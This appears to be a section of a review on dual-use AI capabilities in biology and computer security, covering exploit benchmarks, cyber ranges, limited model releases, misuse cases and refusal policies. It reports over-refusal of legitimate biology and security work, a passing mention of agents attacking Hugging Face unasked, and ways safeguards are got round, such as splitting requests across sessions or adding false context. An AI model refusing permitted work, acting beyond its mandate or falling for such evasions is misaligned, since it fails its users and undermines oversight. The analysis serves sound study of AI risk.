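| Generating an organism with hazardous properties | No published study has shown AI design and laboratory validation of a new human pathogen |

To cause a catastrophe, a biological agent would have to reproduce in people, make them ill and probably spread between them. Most new sequences do none of this, so Chan and colleagues argue that evaluators should concentrate on abilities associated with large-scale harm rather than treat every output of a design tool as equally worrying. The same tools help develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and antitoxins, and broad restrictions would hold these back too.

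The argument is convincing, but a developer can't use the hierarchy alone to decide what to restrict, because it ranks abilities by technical achievement, and danger doesn't rise evenly with achievement. Designing a harmless virus that infects bacteria ranks near the top. Reproducing an existing pathogen requires no design ability, so a developer who watched only the highest levels would overlook the practical advice that a language model can give.

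The review partly deals with this in a separate ranking of risks, which is also based on who can use an ability and what it affects. Protein design gets a moderate rating by itself and a higher one when the user can also order DNA or run an automated laboratory. Abilities that defeat an existing safeguard get a high rating, as does running experiments without human supervision. The ranking is a judgement, and Chan and colleagues say nobody has validated it as a way of scoring risk.

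### What safeguards cost biologists

Biologists who study dangerous things for good reasons are the most likely to run into safeguards. A virologist working on a vaccine has to ask how a virus escapes the immune system, and a filter based on subject alone will block the question. Ekins, whose experiment helped start the discussion, has asked whether people would use restrictions on AI as "a broader attack on science".

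SecureBio found evidence that researchers can lose a lot of help when models refuse questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions in a test on methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer, so researchers were losing good help with routine work. GPT-5.5 declined so many questions from SecureBio's virologists that they had trouble finding out how much it knew about their fields.

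Developers can reply that refusals have become more precise. In a later SecureBio test, GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on answered 99% of the safe prompts. But it refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Neither figure covers the dual-use questions in between, which would include the vaccine researcher's.

The wording of such questions is often not enough to decide whether a model should help. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic, after disrupting several suspicious uses of its models in biology, acknowledged that intent is hard to determine and that skilled actors can hide their motives. The company concluded that it needs to verify users through their accounts and institutions. OpenAI similarly reserves its models' most sensitive biological abilities for users it trusts.

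Verified access is a better answer to the complaint than a stricter filter, since it lets known laboratories ask questions that anonymous users can't. But a researcher at a small institute, or in a country that an American company distrusts, may struggle to prove that their work is legitimate. An insider with a university account would pass the check, and Chan and colleagues warn that insiders make safeguards on models less effective.

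OpenAI points out that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so a developer doesn't have to block every one. Stopping a later step can be enough. One such step happens outside the model, where companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the sequence before turning a digital design into a physical molecule. These checks burden honest biologists much less than refusing to discuss viruses does, and they also work on designs from tools that cannot refuse. The checks have to keep improving, because researchers have found that AI tools can redesign harmful proteins in ways that older screening software missed. They warned the people responsible for the software, and revised versions caught far more of the redesigned proteins.

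## Computer security: finding flaws to repair or to exploit

An exploit is already code, so once a model has written one, anybody who can reach a vulnerable computer can try it. Computer security has no equivalent of the check that a DNA synthesis company can run on a design before making it. Defenders also write exploits for good reasons, so a developer can't simply treat exploit-writing as the harmful part of the work.

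### The work that both sides do

Suppose a program for viewing medical scans crashes when someone opens a damaged file. A security engineer at the firm that makes the program reads the code to find the fault, works out whether an outsider could use it to do anything worse than cause a crash, and builds a file that triggers it every time. An extortionist trying to break into a hospital's computer systems would start with the same steps.

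Security researchers call the engineer's file a proof of concept, and it is standard evidence that a repair is needed. Software makers receive many mistaken reports, and a file that crashes the program shows them that the reported flaw is real. They can also use the file to check that the repair works.

A proof of concept shows that someone can reach a flaw, but not that an attacker could do harm with it, as *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out. An exploit shows that harm is possible, for instance by running commands that the program should never allow. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) notes that this stronger evidence also helps defenders judge how severe a flaw is, decide what to repair first and check whether their protections hold.

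GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI released to approved customers in November, has done both jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and showed that 30 known issues were more severe than people had thought.

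### Where the paths part

The engineer and the extortionist do the same work until they know what the flaw can do. The engineer then repairs it or, if it is in someone else's software, reports it privately to the maintainers and withholds the details until users can install a fix. The extortionist keeps the flaw secret and looks for a target that runs the program, such as a hospital.

Even breaking into a computer system can be legitimate. Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find out whether a criminal could break in. Testers and criminals may do identical work up to the point where a criminal would steal or destroy something.

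Defensive and offensive work overlap more in computer security than in biology. A vaccine researcher rarely has to prove that a virus could start an outbreak, and the laboratory trials of AI assistance used harmless substitutes. The engineer's test copy of the scan viewer is the same program that the hospital runs, so a demonstration that works on one may well work on the other. An attacker can also copy the program for free and practise on it in private, losing only minutes to a mistake, while a biologist might lose a week.

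To cause a catastrophe with an exploit, an extortionist still has to get it to the right computer, move from there to the systems that matter and avoid detection by the people watching the network. A model's ability to write the exploit does not show how much of the rest it can do.

### Helping an attacker, or carrying out the attack

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes "uplift" from "autonomy". With uplift, a person runs the attack and the model helps with parts of it, such as explaining unfamiliar code or writing a small tool. With autonomy, the model does nearly everything, from studying the target to reaching the final objective.

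An intruder who gets help from a model may be faster and more skilled, but each attack still takes some of their time. Someone with an autonomous system can attack as many targets at once as they can pay for. Autonomy could also matter more for beginners, because they don't have to be able to follow the model's advice. Both kinds of attack are misuse, unlike the one OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

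Liu and colleagues measured uplift using capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models worked without human help, so the results measure uplift only indirectly. They solved easy and medium-difficulty puzzles quickly, consistently failed those that needed long planning, and recovered poorly from errors.

These findings were soon out of date. The puzzles came from a collection called Cybench, and in April Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge in the collection with a 100% success rate on single attempts, according to Rathod's (2026) summary of Anthropic's documentation.

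### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym to measure how well AI models can turn a demonstrated flaw into a working exploit. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as video software, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. For each flaw, a model gets the program's code, a description, an input that triggers the flaw and a running copy to attack. The model succeeds if it runs code with privileges it shouldn't have and retrieves a secret as proof. A second AI system checks that the model used the assigned flaw rather than an easier one.

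With two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and no other model exploited more than 15. In another 69 and 90 cases respectively, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret by using a different flaw, usually a more useful one they had come across while studying the assigned one. Wang and colleagues left these cases out of the main score, but they are evidence that the models can also find flaws other than the ones they are assigned.

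The main results come from programs with some standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful cases with these protections on, the number of successful exploits fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5. The protections therefore stopped most of the exploits, but 45 would still be enough for an attacker.

In other ways, the scores probably understate what the models can do. Each model had one attempt per flaw, and in a longer run Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, so 17.5% of the total may be a much larger share of the exploitable ones.

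Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 flaws, even though the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The newer model often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. Its low score may therefore partly reflect a propensity to give up, and a more insistent user might have got it to exploit more flaws.

The developers had also switched off their safeguards for the tests. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 exploited nothing, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. However, this test used ordinary instructions, and a determined attacker would try to disguise the request.

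Scores have risen quickly since May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September announcement of that model, compares several newer ones.

| Model | Flaws exploited | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues, May |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues, May |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI, September |
| Claude Fable 5.1, in its less restricted Mythos version | 30.4% | OpenAI, September |
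| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Bot Mutiny, November |

The May and September figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI ran Astra and Sol without a time limit, which accounts for some of the apparent progress. But Astra also did much better than Sol under the same conditions, so the trend is real.

### From single flaws to whole networks

ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw in a program and a running copy of that program. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cyber ranges" to test more of an attack. These are practice networks in which a model has to carry out a long series of steps by itself.

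In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defences, and the model started with a foothold inside. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* therefore reported in April that the model couldn't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

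That limit held for less than eight months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range with stronger security controls. AISI had not planted a route through it, so the models had to find their own. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

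AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so these results measure capability and not what the public can get.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". Astra broke into AISI's fairly well-defended practice network every time, but these results show that it still fails against many individual targets.

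### Mythos and its limited release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said at the same time that it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. Three examples, all since repaired, give an idea of the range:

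- A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

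Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic say they were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine these into a complete one. This ability was unusual among the models tested on ExploitBench, a set of 41 repaired flaws in V8. All of them could trigger the flaws, but only two gained full control of V8. Mythos Preview did so in 21 cases, and the other model in 2, with the help of proprietary software.

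Some people thought Mythos Preview was overhyped. Epoch AI, a research group, found that part of the disagreement came from people talking about different versions of the model, and part from older benchmarks on which both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum. The group concluded that, on harder tests, Mythos Preview was clearly a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

Anthropic does not appear to have set out to build a hacking model. It attributes the ability to Mythos Preview's strong coding and reasoning, and Rathod quotes the company as calling it a "downstream consequence" of general improvements. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the model had no training on security tasks.

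This is Anthropic's own account, and a model "not trained on security tasks" may still have had a lot of relevant practice, since learning to fix bugs involves learning to find them. But the account is plausible. If the ability comes with good programming, a company can't avoid it by leaving hacking out of the training, at least not without making the model a worse programmer. Companies can also train for the ability deliberately. OpenAI trained the model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

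Anthropic limited the release to give defenders a head start. It gave access to large technology and security companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. For the many unrepaired flaws, it published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that hid the details but would let it prove later what it had known. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model publicly until safeguards could control its most dangerous abilities.

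Choosing large maintainers first makes sense because one repair in Linux or a browser protects a huge number of people. But it leaves out the small firms and volunteers who write much of the other software and are less able to find flaws by themselves. In October, after the June releases and the licence order that briefly interrupted them, Anthropic launched an expanded programme with three levels of access for which security professionals can apply.

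OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, anyone with access could use the model to review and repair code, but the model would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI planned to let vetted defenders do more. Attackers' and defenders' work overlaps most in writing these exploits, so the restriction affects defenders too. An unvetted volunteer can use the model to repair a flaw in their own code, but may struggle to get the evidence that would persuade someone else to repair a flaw in another program.

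### Who gains

OpenAI argues that AI currently gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage", and calls this period a "defender's window". Its *Defense Factory* cites two reasons: defenders can let a model directly access their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers have to rely on weaker ones that anyone can download.

There is good evidence that defenders can benefit. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the Firefox reports, according to OpenAI. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test version of its own cloud platform, and found and repaired several real problems. Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI's publicly available tools found 13 issues with his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the course of an hour.

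Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, admits that many of the 13 probably weren't exploitable on their own. Repair was also very easy in this example because he owned the site and could approve every change, including a move to a different hosting company, whereas a hospital couldn't make such changes in an hour.

Defenders' advantage from having their own source code is shrinking. Much important software is open source, so attackers can read it too. For other software, they have to work from the finished program, which used to be slow. On SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, Astra worked out the logic of 88.0% of programs at the first attempt without seeing their source code, compared with 55.9% for Sol. Defenders still know things that attackers can't learn from the program, such as how the defenders' network fits together and which machines matter.

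Defenders' head start depends on how quickly similar abilities spread. In April OpenAI wrote that AI with advanced cyber abilities would almost certainly become available worldwide. In May Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Brockman wrote in August that downloadable models were only "a few months behind the frontier", and OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says that agents can already conduct long operations with such models. If Brockman is right, the head start on any particular ability lasts months. These estimates come from companies that sell frontier models and benefit if defenders hurry to buy them, but the estimates also weaken the companies' case that restricting access protects people for long.

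Whether a few months is enough depends on repair. Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything, release it and get users to install it. AI has sped up the first steps far more visibly than the last. OpenAI recently had more than 250 of its people use its newest cyber models to find and repair flaws across the company. It published weekly counts of urgent findings marked as completed, but noted that "completed" did not mean anyone had independently verified the repair in live systems.

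A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. ExploitBench reproduces this situation by giving models the fix along with the vulnerable program. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, and it still scored 39.0% on the newer flaws that OpenAI used to check that result, which is high enough to make slow updates dangerous. A factory that installs updates once a year gives attackers months to exploit a flaw, whereas a browser that updates itself overnight gives them little time.

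Some software will never be fixed because its maker has closed or the volunteer who maintained it stopped years ago, yet devices that contain it are still running. OpenAI counts insecure software and underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades. When a model finds flaws in such software, knowing about them helps the devices' owners only if they can replace the devices or disconnect them from the network, but attackers can exploit any of the flaws.

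The evidence so far supports OpenAI's view for organisations that control their software, have access to strong models and can install repairs quickly. It gives much less reason to think that a small hospital with old equipment, which is a more likely victim, is better off.

In the longer run, Brockman expects AI to change the economics of security in defenders' favour. OpenAI is training models to write code with far fewer flaws, and models that are good at mathematics could prove that programs have certain security properties, which is too laborious for people to do on a large scale. This is the best argument for optimism, because it would prevent flaws from being introduced. But it applies mainly to new software, and existing software can contain old flaws like the one in OpenBSD, which went undiscovered for 27 years.

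## Misuse: what a person does with a model

Misuse occurs when a person with a harmful aim uses a model to pursue it, and harm follows unless the plan fails. A capability can go unused for years, and a model's ability to find a flaw in a hospital's software, like the flaw itself, does no harm until somebody exploits it.

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". They concede that people disagree about what is harmful, so they keep to cases that most people would condemn. Their definition covers misuse whether or not anyone has been hurt yet, unlike Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use, which requires malicious reuse to have happened.

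### The parts of a misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them, a fraud, has all the parts of misuse.

An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps designed to make users pay to keep talking to partners who didn't exist. It advertised the service as fully human. The studio got access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through resellers that evaded the company's regional restrictions, and used it to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The harm was the money users spent and the deception itself. Some of the people deceived had told a persona about a serious illness.

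The fraud depended on real people as well as the model. The studio hired them to make video calls, because a persona that never appeared on camera would have aroused suspicion.

Using a model for a harmful plan is still misuse if the plan fails at the last step. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an incompetent assassin can likewise be charged with attempted murder.

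### Misuse with and without a dual-use capability

Capability and misuse vary independently, so there are four combinations. Each has real examples.

| | No misuse | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Dual-use capability** | GPT-6 Cyber finds serious flaws in Firefox for its maker to repair | A Chinese-speaking group has Claude look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and tries to break into government systems |
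| **No dual-use capability** | Russian freelancers who built software for an attack drone swarm use eight other accounts for ordinary work | The dating-app fraud; sexual deepfakes |

Misuse describes what people do with a model on a given occasion. The team of freelancers, for example, misused Claude from one account and used it harmlessly from the others.

Sexual deepfakes are fake pornographic images of real people, made without their consent. Anderljung and Hazell note that people could already make such images with Photoshop, but AI has made realistic ones much easier to produce. The harm to a victim can be grave, but it is far below the scale of mass casualties in the definition of a dual-use capability, so this is ordinary misuse.

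Anthropic's cases are harder to sort, because the worst outcomes didn't always involve the most specialised abilities.

| Who | What they used Claude for | Ability needed | Dual-use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Phishing, break-ins, and rewriting malware until security products stopped detecting it | Carrying out intrusions | Yes |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Searching 1.8 million Android apps for leaked credentials and stealing data for extortion | Carrying out intrusions | Yes, though most began with a stolen credential |
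| A consultant to Mali's security authorities | Designing a system to intercept communications on every mobile network in the country | Software engineering | Doubtful |
| A China-aligned operator | Profiling Uyghurs in Syria and writing to them in the local dialect | Translation and sorting text | Doubtful |
| Biologists in five projects | Planning experiments, drafting grant applications and redesigning toxins | Biological research | Yes, but no proof of a harmful aim |
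| A procurement manager in Moscow | Disguising the buyer in orders for restricted goods | Office correspondence | No |

The cyberattacks fit the definition best. The group that searched for unknown flaws used one automated process to find more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Anthropic says that individuals sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is the company's own estimate of uplift, made without a comparison group. It is consistent with Anthropic's separate study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which found that high-risk actors now differ from others in how they orchestrate an attack and no longer in their technical skill.

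Surveillance is a borderline case. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. That looks like a material contribution, and persecution can be severe. But the abilities involved are programming, translating and sorting text, which most customers pay for. No limit on skill would block a unit that hunts dissidents without also blocking a firm that studies shoppers. Calling these abilities dual-use would be defensible, but it wouldn't help a developer decide what to restrict.

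In the biology cases, the ability is clearly dual-use, but the misuse is uncertain. One researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help people recognise a dangerous strain in nature or create one. Anthropic classifies the five cases as "biological misuse", and ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) repeated the word. Yet the company says that the people were working scientists and that it does not assert they intended harm. They evaded its access rules, which is a breach of contract and a reason for suspicion but does not establish a harmful aim. Despite the headline, Anthropic's filters let much of the toxin work through, because they target known weapons of mass harm and these compounds were new.

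The older meaning of "dual-use" can cause confusion in the procurement manager's case. Some of the goods he wanted, such as German magnetometers, were dual-use because they had both civilian and military uses. But Claude found middlemen and drafted business emails for him, which did not take a dual-use capability.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, and says they aren't typical. They show what kinds of misuse occur, but not how common each kind is.

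### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools to help steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that American agencies blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies the accusation.

Constantin (2026) summarises the exchange's own account in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist. The coding test at the end contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer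 and the exchange's internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on its wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and began emptying the wallets.

This was plainly misuse, because people with a harmful aim caused an enormous loss with the help of an AI tool. The attackers got access in an unusual way, by taking over a computer whose owner was entitled to use the tool, rather than by opening an account with an AI company or tricking a model into ignoring its rules.

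The ability is harder to classify. The theft involved a dual-use capability if the tool found a new flaw in the developers' systems, but it was ordinary misuse on a vast scale if the tool only carried out routine commands with permissions it already had. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal takes roughly the second view, arguing that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, a less capable model would have worked almost as well for the thieves, and narrower permissions would have been a better defence than a stricter filter.

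### Carelessness and "reasonably foreseeable misuse"

Anderljung and Hazell exclude accidents and incompetent use from misuse, because the person doesn't intend harm. For example, a nurse trying to help patients might ask a program built for booking appointments which of them are most urgent, and a seriously ill patient might wait too long as a result.

This would count as misuse under the EU's AI Act, which defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition does not require intent to harm. For high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applications, the Act requires providers to assess the risks of this kind of misuse as well as those of normal use.

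The two definitions overlap, since a provider can foresee some malicious use, but the kinds of misuse they describe call for different remedies. A clear warning on the booking program, or a version that won't rank patients, would probably stop the nurse, but a warning would not stop a fraudster, who already knows the use is forbidden. The Act's definition also depends on an intended purpose, which is easy to identify for a booking program but much harder for a general-purpose model.

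### Restricting the ability or acting later

Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" with three points at which someone can intervene. Before the act, a developer or government can limit what the person can do. After the act, others can limit the damage, for example by removing a fake image before it spreads. Once harm has occurred, courts can punish the culprit and victims can get compensation.

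They describe interventions made before misuse occurs as restrictions on "capabilities", a term they use broadly. It covers training a model to be bad at a harmful task, but also filters, checks on users and controls on computer chips or chemical ingredients. Many of these are safeguards that leave the model's own ability unchanged.

Early restrictions tend to be blunt. A developer who sees a request for a persuasive email doesn't know who will receive it, whereas a bank investigating a complaint can see the email, the payment and the victim. Anderljung and Hazell therefore propose weighing the harm that a restriction prevents against the legitimate use that it hinders. They multiply two ratios:

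- The **value ratio** is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use.
- The **targetedness ratio** is the share of misuse that the restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate use that it catches by mistake, adjusted for how strongly it affects each.

Suppose a model handles a million honest requests worth one unit each, and a thousand misuses that each do 100 units of harm. The value ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 80% of the misuses and 2% of the honest requests has a targetedness ratio of 40. The product of the two ratios is 4, which equals the harm prevented (80,000 units) divided by the value lost (20,000). A cruder filter that blocks 40% of the misuses and 10% of the honest requests has a product of 0.4, so it does more harm than good. But if each misuse did 10,000 units of harm, even the cruder filter would have a product of 40.

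Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are sometimes justified despite being blunt. The case is strongest when later measures won't work, when the possible harm is very large, or when a restriction barely affects legitimate users. Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions, because defending every possible target is impossible, punishment comes too late for the victims, and an attack could do very large harm. Even there, Anderljung and Hazell expect controls on ingredients and on companies that synthesise chemicals to matter more than controls on AI.

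Ordinary misuse usually fails these tests. A message written to trick an employee into revealing a password can look just like a sales email, so a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop a lot of honest marketing. Later measures are also more useful against fraud. American law limits cardholders' losses from credit card fraud, which gives banks a reason to invest in preventing it, and they can do so whether or not models are allowed to write persuasive prose.

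Sexual deepfakes are partly an exception. Anderljung and Hazell argue that programs built only to remove the clothes from people's photographs should not exist, because they have almost no legitimate use. General image models have many legitimate uses, so for these they prefer measures that help others act later, such as invisible marks that let a social media platform recognise the model's images. They also mention removing sexual images from the training data, as OpenAI did for an early image model. This reduces the model's ability to make such images, and unlike the filter in early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, it can't be switched off by deleting a few lines of code.

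The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows the numbers it requires. The harm of a misuse is hard to value, most honest use goes unrecorded, and developers don't detect every misuse. The formula is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

### When the purpose is invisible

Often nothing in a request distinguishes misuse from honest work, so a filter can't target misuse well. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a program to optimise their properties. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the same program could optimise a compound to cause paralysis.

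Asking users what they want doesn't solve this, because malicious users can lie and honest users may not know how their work will be used. Anthropic notes that thousands of scientists worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and that most of them believed their research was basic or defensive. If one of these scientists had asked a model for help, the person intending harm would have been someone other than the user.

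Models nevertheless respond to stated aims. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models two requests with different opening remarks. Both requests asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, copy those files and delete the activity logs. All three models refused one request and carried out the other.

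### Judging the content of a request

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose judging a request by what it would accomplish and ignoring the user's claimed aim. They also reject judging requests by topic, because banning anything related to hacking would mostly hurt defenders. Security experts helped them choose five dimensions to assess.

For example, an administrator might ask a model to review the rules on who can open which files in a company's cloud account and rewrite them to remove any access people don't need.

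| Dimension | What it measures | Scale | The administrator's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full | None |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the request could lead to if the user were an attacker | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic | Negligible |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert | Apprentice |
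| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people ask for this | Five steps from extremely rare to extremely common | Occasional |

Linder and colleagues rate this request's risk and frequency themselves. The other ratings follow from their definitions, though an expert could argue for a neighbouring category. Under the strictest policy they illustrate, a model answers only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and this request easily meets both conditions.

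Small changes to a request can change its rating. Asking a model to check a private program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Asking it to look for common security flaws contributes a little, and asking for an exploit as well contributes meaningfully. If the user also asks the model to find vulnerable computers and run the exploit against them, the model would be doing nearly the whole attack. The last three requests share a topic, so a rule based on topic would treat them alike.

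The dimensions also separate requests that older classifications of attacks treat as the same. Making a program start automatically when someone logs in to Windows is simple and common. Doing the equivalent on a particular make of network device requires expertise, and few honest users need it. Linder and colleagues rate the second request riskier.

The strict policy would block harmless requests if a developer applied it to everything. For example, it would block converting photographs from one format to another, because that has negligible defensive benefit. The developer therefore has to identify which requests concern security before applying the policy.

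More seriously, the method assesses each request separately, so an attacker can divide a job into pieces that each contribute little. Linder and colleagues call this request segmentation and admit they don't solve it. Anthropic saw an Iranian user do this. Claude refused nine times out of ten when the user asked for openly malicious software, but the company's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks across several sessions.

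The ratings are also opinions. Experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks require, and how often honest people make certain requests, because they had worked in different organisations. Records of real requests would be a better way to judge frequency. Linder and colleagues have built a clear way to write down and debate a policy, but they haven't shown that following such a policy would reduce harm.

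### How well models draw the line

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with safer security requests and refuse riskier ones. They collected 430 tasks, each based on a program with a known flaw, and divided each task into three phases. The model explains a flaw in the code in the analysis phase, then writes a proof of concept, and finally writes an exploit. This makes 1,290 requests for each model.

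This test always counts explaining a flaw as safe and writing an exploit as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts rated each one by how much work an attacker would still have to do. At level 1, a proof of concept only triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program. At level 4, it already does something an attacker wants, or would after a trivial change such as a different file name. Levels 1 and 2 count as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

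To check that the levels were meaningful, Saebo and colleagues gave two models a working proof of concept and asked for an exploit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 26 of 27 cases with a level 4 example and in 15 without one. The boundary is less firm than this result suggests, because pairs of experts agreed on which side of it a proof of concept fell only 82.4% of the time.

None of the ten models drew the line well.

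| Models | Safer proofs of concept refused | Riskier proofs of concept refused | Risky requests completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (all open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3–63.6% |

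The last column comes from a subset of tasks whose results Saebo and colleagues could check automatically.

The five strictest models refused every proof of concept, however harmless. GPT-6 Astra did best among them because it refused only five of the 430 requests for analysis. Even so, it did slightly worse than a rule that answers every request for analysis and refuses everything else, without judging danger. Opus 5.5 answered 37.6% of the safe requests. Opus 4.8 wrote a larger share of the dangerous proofs of concept than of the safe ones.

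For the seven closed models, 99.5% of refusals came from the companies' filters or an automatic switch to another model. The results therefore describe safeguards more than the models' own propensities. In 12 cases that the test counted as refusals, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced working proofs of concept or exploits before a safeguard stopped them.

Saebo and colleagues then added a few sentences of context to 50 of the tasks. The user claimed to be a student with an assignment, an engineer on the software's own security team, or a tester with a client's written permission, or told the model that it was taking a benchmark. The added context made little difference to three of the five models. GPT-5.6 Terra became more compliant, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the context. A false explanation could therefore make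 it more dangerous. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it answered fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, so even an honest explanation could make it less helpful.

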